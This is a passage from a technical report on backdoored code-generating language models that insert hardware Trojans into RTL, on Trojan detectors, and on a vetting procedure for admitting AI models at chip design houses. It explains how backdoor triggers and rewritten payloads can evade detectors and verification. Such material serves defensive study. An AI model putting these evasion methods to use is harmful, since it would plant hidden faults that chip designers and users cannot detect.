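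Models may remember published Trojans, but Gemini's results on the altered code suggest that it was doing more than recalling them. However, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%, at 95% confidence. The test also included no clean designs, so it can't show how often the models would report a Trojan where there was none. The models were better at detecting Trojans than at locating them. On the altered code, only 20% of the lines that GPT-4o identified as payload were correct, and 33% of those that Gemini identified. These figures come from the 2024 preprint of *TrojanWhisper*, which tested models that are now old. A journal version was published in 2026.

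Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test in *TrojanLoC*. They took about 4,000 clean circuits from the VeriGen collection and had GPT-4.1 insert four kinds of Trojan, which gave more than 17,000 infected designs. A language model fine-tuned on RTL turns each design into a list of numbers, and a conventional classifier sorts these lists into clean and infected. *TrojanLoC* found about 99% of the Trojans. It also ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were, and the malicious lines fell within the top 3–5%, so a reviewer would have much less to read. GNN4TJ, an older detector based on a graph neural network, classified only 27% of the designs correctly.

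Judging from its published precision, the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 4% to 8% of clean designs. At that rate, a chip with 2,000 clean modules would produce 80 to 160 false alarms. The rate could be higher for RTL written by a language model. In the training data, the clean circuits came from public sources and all the infected ones had passed through GPT-4.1, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. Xiao and colleagues removed comments and suspicious names, but they didn't test the classifier on clean circuits written by a language model. They also don't say whether they kept all versions of a circuit together when they split the data into training and test sets. The fine-tuned models inside the detector are themselves third-party Verilog checkpoints, including one from the CodeV family.

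Hayashi and Ruggiero, in *Hardware Trojan Detection in Open-source Hardware Designs using Machine Learning* (2026), included processors, cryptocurrency hardware and post-quantum encryption circuits among 3,808 examples. A decision tree that only counts words was 97.5% accurate. Llama 3.3, working through a checklist, found 99.58% of the Trojans but was only 70.14% accurate. Half of the examples were clean, so its false-alarm rate was

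$$1 - (2 \times 0.7014 - 0.9958) \approx 59\%$$

A detector that flags most clean designs is little help to an engineer. The word counter did much better, wrongly flagging about 0.1% of them, but there are reasons to doubt this result. Word counts capture little of what a circuit does, and renaming signals could easily change them. Hayashi and Ruggiero also balanced the two classes by oversampling, which repeats examples. If copies of one design ended up in both the training and test data, the test was too easy.

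Engineers can also search for Trojans after synthesis, when the RTL has become a network of gates. Cadence organised a contest on this in 2025, with ten known types of Trojan. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) compares the contest results with its own method, LoRD, which uses hand-written rules instead of machine learning. One rule looks for a group of registers that store the previous input, a comparison with fixed values, and a single register that can force a reset.

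| Detector | Test set | Trojans found | False alarms on clean designs | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Faruque and colleagues) | 14 infected designs | 14 of 14 | Not measured | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-4o (Faruque and colleagues) | The same 14 | 14 of 14 | Not measured | 12 of 14 |
| Classifier (Xiao and colleagues) | About 4,400 modules | About 99% | Roughly 4–8% | Not reported |
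| Word counts (Hayashi and Ruggiero) | Drawn from 3,808 examples | 95% | About 0.1% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 with checklist (Hayashi and Ruggiero) | Drawn from 3,808 examples | 99.6% | About 59% | Not reported |
| Top five contest teams | 40 infected and 20 clean netlists | Not reported | 30% on average | Not reported |
| LoRD (Nader Tehrani and colleagues) | The same 60 netlists | 40 of 40 | 1 of 20 | Not reported |

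LoRD did well because its developers knew the ten types and wrote rules for them, with thresholds set on the contest's public examples. Those rules might miss an eleventh type. In the same study, a small language model that labelled individual gates was wrong about 80% of the gates it flagged, although machine learning is supposed to generalise better. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also cite a warning that some earlier detectors may owe their high accuracy to overly narrow tests.

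An attacker can choose payloads that the public detectors miss, for example by rewriting Trojans with agents like those in TrojanGYM before poisoning the training data. A detector is still worth running, because it costs less than a cent per small design and may point an engineer to the right ten lines. A clean result shouldn't replace any of the other checks.

### Is existing verification enough?

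The argument for relying on existing verification is that every design goes through it before manufacture, no matter who or what wrote the RTL. A careful team would very likely catch the payloads printed in the RTL-Breaker paper.

Mankali and colleagues acknowledge the objection that attackers won't use such easy payloads. In August 2026, Knechtel and colleagues repeated that a backdoored model's modifications can evade standard functional checks, and Faruque and colleagues point out that test patterns can't guarantee finding a well-hidden Trojan. Verification teams plan their work around likely mistakes, which don't depend on a single value in four billion as a Trojan's trigger can.

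The second view is more convincing for blocks where a single hidden condition could do serious harm. The tools for checking them mostly exist, but the usual verification plan tests whether the circuit does everything in the specification, and a Trojan adds something the specification doesn't mention. For these blocks, an engineer should also trace every comparison with a constant, every counter and every stored value back to a requirement. This is slow, but the block that checks access to a debug port may be only a few hundred lines long. If nobody can find a requirement for a piece of logic, the team should remove it and run the tests again.

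## How a design house can vet and admit AI components

Checking RTL this closely takes time, and a team that is late for tape-out will be tempted to skip it. A design house therefore needs to decide in advance which models its engineers may use, for which work, and who is responsible for that decision. Governments and vendors have published advice on choosing AI components, but it barely covers chip design.

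### Official and industry guidance

The most detailed official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency. The revision added recommendations that organisations require a bill of materials for AI systems, quarantine outside data on isolated machines until it passes tests, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved.

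The revision also drops the 25% figure for organisations hit by data poisoning and mentions only "several organisations". It gives no reason, but nobody should rely on the old figure.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt malicious changes. It can break up malware hidden in the weights, but some backdoors appear only after compression or fine-tuning, so a design house that follows this advice should test the altered model.

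In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on open-weight models, which Microsoft announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The paper's main advice, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Testing cannot show that a file is the one its developer released. If a model has no signature, as with an unsigned Verilog checkpoint, a design house can still use it but should record its integrity as an open risk. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and gains when companies adopt them, so its support for advice that slows adoption is a reason to take the advice seriously.

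The US standards institute NIST has two relevant projects on AI, both unfinished:

- The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, explain that it extends supplier checks to the origin and integrity of data. NIST still listed it as a draft in August 2026, when it published the workshop report by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*.
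- The control overlays select measures from NIST's catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. An outline from NIST (2026) plans separate volumes for predictive AI, which would suit a hotspot classifier, and for adapting generative AI, which would suit a fine-tuned Verilog model. Anyone searching for them now needs the title NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September executive order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

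NIST and a SEMI consortium have also written a draft profile for the chip industry. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025) divides the industry into factories, company IT, and equipment and tooling. A design house's servers would come under company IT, but RTL and the models that write it have no category of their own. SEMI invited comments from fabless companies, which design chips and pay others to make them.

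In a talk summarised by SEMI, Daniel O'Loughlin recommended keeping a traceable record of every step in a device's creation. His list of exposed points includes EDA vendors and suppliers of circuit blocks but not AI models, though the record could easily be extended to cover them. For an AI-generated block, it would start with the prompt and the hash of the model used.

All of this is voluntary for a private design house, unless a customer writes it into a contract.

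### What carries over from licensed circuit blocks

A licensed circuit block often arrives as encrypted RTL or a finished layout, which the buyer can't read. The supplier normally delivers a datasheet, an integration guide, a testbench, timing limits and a list of known errors, and may also name the manufacturing processes in which the block has already worked. In 2021 the standards body Accellera added SA-EDI, a format for security information. The supplier uses it to list the assets the block has to protect (such as a key), the ports that could affect those assets, and the known weaknesses that might apply.

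A design house can ask a model's publisher for much the same things. The model's error list would cover the kinds of circuit it often gets wrong and any poisoned files since found in its training data. The design house can also keep its usual practices of freezing the approved version, assessing the supplier, and warning every project that uses a component when a new error is found.

Design houses trust a purchased circuit block more once it has worked in silicon, and this is the vetting habit that transfers worst to AI models. The next chip will contain the same purchased circuit, so past success is good evidence. A model, however, writes a new circuit for each request. If the model has a backdoor and the eleventh prompt is the first to contain the trigger, ten working chips from earlier prompts are little evidence that the next circuit is safe. A design house can therefore do most of its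 checking of a purchased block once, on arrival, but has to check every block a model writes.

### Legal duties that produce evidence

Some laws require suppliers to disclose information they might otherwise withhold, but these laws vary widely by country. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the rules in the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Two EU laws are the most relevant to a design house.

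The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. Proqtor, a vendor, points out that this also applies to providers of free and open-source models. In the European Commission's template, providers list the web domains that supplied the most text. A summary might therefore include GitHub, but not the repository or commit that a design house would need. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, have until August 2027 to comply.

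Fine-tuned checkpoints usually escape the duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Suppose a university group fine-tunes it on 12,000 Verilog samples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the group adds

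$$\frac{3 \times 12{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{5.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.0007\%$$

to the original training. The law produces a little evidence about the base model and none about the fine-tuning, where an attacker can add a backdoor most cheaply.

The second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for digital products, including many chips. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and from December 2027 they will have to check the components they buy and keep a bill of materials for the software in each product. A model that wrote the RTL isn't part of the finished chip, so the bill needn't mention it. The Act helps more with design software, because an EDA program sold in the EU will normally need its own bill. The authorities can demand to see the bill, but customers can't, so a design house needs a contract that gives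 it access.

### Country of origin

Some governments restrict models by country of origin. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. In July 2026, US officials were considering limits on access to Chinese models, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). More than 20 technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

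American models can become unavailable too. In *The Model You Downloaded*, the newsletter writer siliconsandstudio describes a June 2026 US directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A design house using either one mid-project would have had to wait or switch models.

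Origin also matters for security, since a government may be able to pressure a developer in its own country, and some governments have more reason than others to sabotage a particular company's chips. But it is weak evidence about any one model. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 models from a distrusted country have a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from everywhere else, and that half of all models come from that country. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Even so, 99.5% of the distrusted country's models would be clean, and the share of backdoored models that came from elsewhere would be

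$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.005} \approx 17\%$$

A company that tested only the distrusted models would never look at that 17%.

The label is also hard to apply because an American publisher can release a model derived from a Chinese one, as NVIDIA did with its Qwen-based Nemotron models. Chang and colleagues conclude that the publisher's country matters for jurisdiction and accountability but doesn't establish technical independence. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, worry about undisclosed training data and unexplained fine-tuning in Chinese open-weight models, but add that models from other countries also have security limitations.

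A design house should record the country of each model's publisher and base model, obey any legal or contractual ban, and give every model the same tests. If the rules change, the record will help the company quickly find the projects that used an affected model.

### What a buyer can learn about open-weight and closed models

The argument over whether open or closed models are safer mixes several risks. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, which sells closed models, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". In the July letter, companies that mostly benefit from open models argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Much of this debate is about misuse by criminals. A design house that fears a hidden fault in its RTL is concerned more narrowly with how much it can find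 out about a model.

| | Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | Closed model on the provider's service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The buyer can hash the files and compare them with the base model | The buyer has only the provider's version name |
| Training data | Usually secret | Usually secret |
| Tests | Prompts, weights and internal signals | Prompts only |
| Changes | None until the buyer makes them | The provider can change the model at any time |
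| Past answers | The buyer can rerun a prompt on the same weights | This depends on whether the provider keeps old versions |
| Recourse | Often no contract with the publisher | A contract, perhaps with compensation |

The open-weight model is clearly better for finding a hidden fault. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that audits which test only inputs and outputs can't show what a modified version of a model might do.

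The last row shows the closed model's advantage, which is a contract with the provider. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may get no compensation from the developer for harmful or inaccurate output. A contract gives the provider a financial reason to be careful and the buyer someone to contact if something goes wrong, though it doesn't make the RTL safer.

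### Admitting a Verilog checkpoint, step by step

Suppose a design house wants a local model to write RTL for a sensor chip. An engineer finds a checkpoint on Hugging Face that a university group fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The group says it used 12,000 filtered samples from RTLCoder, but it hasn't published the filtered set.

1. **Intended use.** The engineer asks for permission to write FIFOs, bus interfaces and register blocks. The request excludes the blocks that store keys or control the debug port. It also explains why the company shouldn't fine-tune the base model itself, which would cost little and leave fewer unknowns. Here, the reason is that the group's checkpoint scores much better than the company's first attempt.
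2. **Provenance record.** The company writes down the account, commit, base model, dataset, country and licence. Licences need attention because The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) finds that their terms vary widely, and they can differ within one model family. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder allows commercial use, for example, but the 3-billion version has a research licence. The group hasn't signed its files, so the engineer asks for the hashes through the email address on the university's website, and they match. The record lists two open risks, the missing signature and the unpublished training data.
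3. **File checks.** A machine without a network connection receives the download. The weights are in safetensors format, but the folder also contains a Python loading program. A standard Qwen model doesn't need one, so the company deletes it. The prompt template is identical to the base model's. The cosine similarity with the base weights is close to 1 in every layer, which supports the group's account of the model's ancestry. The company then makes its own compressed copy.
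4. **Tests.** The engineers test the compressed copy, since that is what they will use. They try 1,500 words from the company's specifications and signal names, two prompts each. At about 1.5 seconds per answer, the 3,000 answers take 75 minutes on one graphics card, although simulating the circuits takes longer. The word "lowpower" makes the model add logic that stops the clock, which nobody asked for. The base model does the same, and an engineer confirms that the logic is harmless, so this isn't evidence that the group planted anything. A trigger scanner finds nothing, which lowers the risk only a little.
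5. **Isolation.** The model runs on a server with no outbound connections and can only return text. The server logs each prompt, answer and model hash.
6. **Output verification.** The verification team writes the assertions from the specification before it sees the RTL. Each block then goes through simulation and formal checks, and an engineer traces every comparison with a constant to a requirement.
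7. **Approval.** The head of verification approves the model for the three kinds of block in the request, for one year, and signs the list of open risks. The engineer who wanted the model doesn't make this decision.
8. **Updates.** A new commit, compression method or prompt template makes the model a new candidate. The company repeats steps 3 and 4 and gives the result a new entry in its registry. With a downloaded model it can choose when to do this. As Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes, an update by the provider of a hosted model can force customers to repeat their evaluations.
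9. **Withdrawal.** Eight months later, somebody reports poisoned files in RTLCoder. The company blocks the model but keeps a copy as evidence. It searches the log for the reported trigger, reruns the matching prompts on the saved copy, and checks those blocks again, starting with the chip closest to tape-out. It then rechecks the remaining blocks, because the report may not name every trigger.

The procedure can still admit a backdoored model. If the attacker chose a trigger word that isn't among the 1,500, step 4 will miss the backdoor, and the company depends on step 6. Step 9 works only if the company has kept the log since the first day.

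### Stricter rules for riskier work

All nine steps would be excessive for a model that only tidies the wording of a manual. None of the guidance above sets levels of vetting for chip design, but the evidence on attacks suggests a scale like the one below. Each row's requirements add to those of the rows above it.

| Use | Additional requirements | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and questions about manuals | Approved copy with recorded hashes, safe file format, no tools, no outside connections | Team leader |
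| Scripts and testbenches | Sandbox for running the code, approved packages only, review by an engineer | Manager of the design tools |
| Ordinary RTL | Full provenance record, trigger tests, independent assertions, log of prompts | Head of verification |
| RTL for keys, debug ports or memory protection | Fine-tuning in-house on checked data, formal proofs, a second design for comparison, every line traced to a requirement | Head of product security, who can also forbid the use of a model |

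Testbenches rank above documentation because a faulty test can let a faulty circuit through. For the last row, writing the RTL by hand may be less work than doing all the checks.

Each approval should cover one use of a model, not the model in general. An engineer who works all day with a model approved for documentation will eventually ask it to write a state machine, and the company can catch this by searching the model's log for Verilog.

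### Questions for an EDA vendor

With a vendor's built-in model, a design house can't carry out most of steps 2 to 4. It has to ask the vendor and make the answers part of the contract. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends terms on audit rights, continuity, shared responsibilities, where the vendor stores data, and whether it may train on that data. For a tool that writes RTL, these could become:

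| Question | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Which base model does the tool use, and which version is running now? | A list of models in the contract, notice before any change, and access to the old version until tape-out |
| Where did the fine-tuning data come from, and who could add to it? | A written record that an independent auditor may inspect in confidence |
| Which tests for hidden triggers did you run, and on which version? | The test reports, and permission for the customer to run its own tests and publish serious findings |
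| Do you train on customers' designs? | A ban on using this customer's data, and disclosure of whether other customers' data goes in |
| What can the agent read, change and contact? | A complete list of permissions and network addresses, with anything else a breach of contract |
| What will you do if you find poisoned data or a tampered model? | Notice within a fixed number of hours, with the affected versions and dates |
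| Can you reproduce an answer from two years ago? | Storage of model versions and settings for as long as the customer supports the chip |

Design houses usually ask whether a vendor trains on customers' designs because they are concerned about secrecy, but the practice also creates a poisoning risk. If a vendor trains one shared model on every customer's RTL, a malicious customer could influence the circuits that others receive.

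A design house should ask a vendor for promises about facts the vendor controls, such as which model it runs and which tests it carried out. The vendor can't know that the model has no backdoor, so a guarantee that it has none is either worthless or a way to charge the customer for taking on the risk. The design house should also check the liability limits, because software contracts often cap compensation at the fees the customer has paid, and a respin can cost far more.

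A small company may not get these terms from a dominant vendor, but it can still ask the questions and restrict how it uses the tool based on the answers. If the vendor won't name its base model, the company can use the tool for documentation and scripts, but shouldn't use it to write the access control for a debug port. If the platform allows it, the company can also connect a model it has admitted itself.

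### How many companies do this

Use of open-weight models seems to be growing faster than the controls on them. In a Capgemini survey that Cybernews cites, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) states that many organisations are not addressing the risks.

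According to Electronic Specifier's *AI risk is on the minds of semiconductor companies*, every semiconductor company in the S&P 500 updated its 2025 filings to acknowledge significant AI threats. Companies write these filings to warn investors, so they show awareness of a risk but not whether the company has acted on it. The article also focuses mostly on leaks and theft of designs rather than backdoors in the AI models that generate designs.

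No one appears to have published a count of design houses that keep a model registry, test for triggers or require a bill of materials. Some may do all three without disclosing it, since chip companies rarely discuss their security measures. The advice is also recent. The Australian agency added the registry to its advice in March 2026, and the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper came out in October, so a survey taken now would mostly measure practices that predate both.
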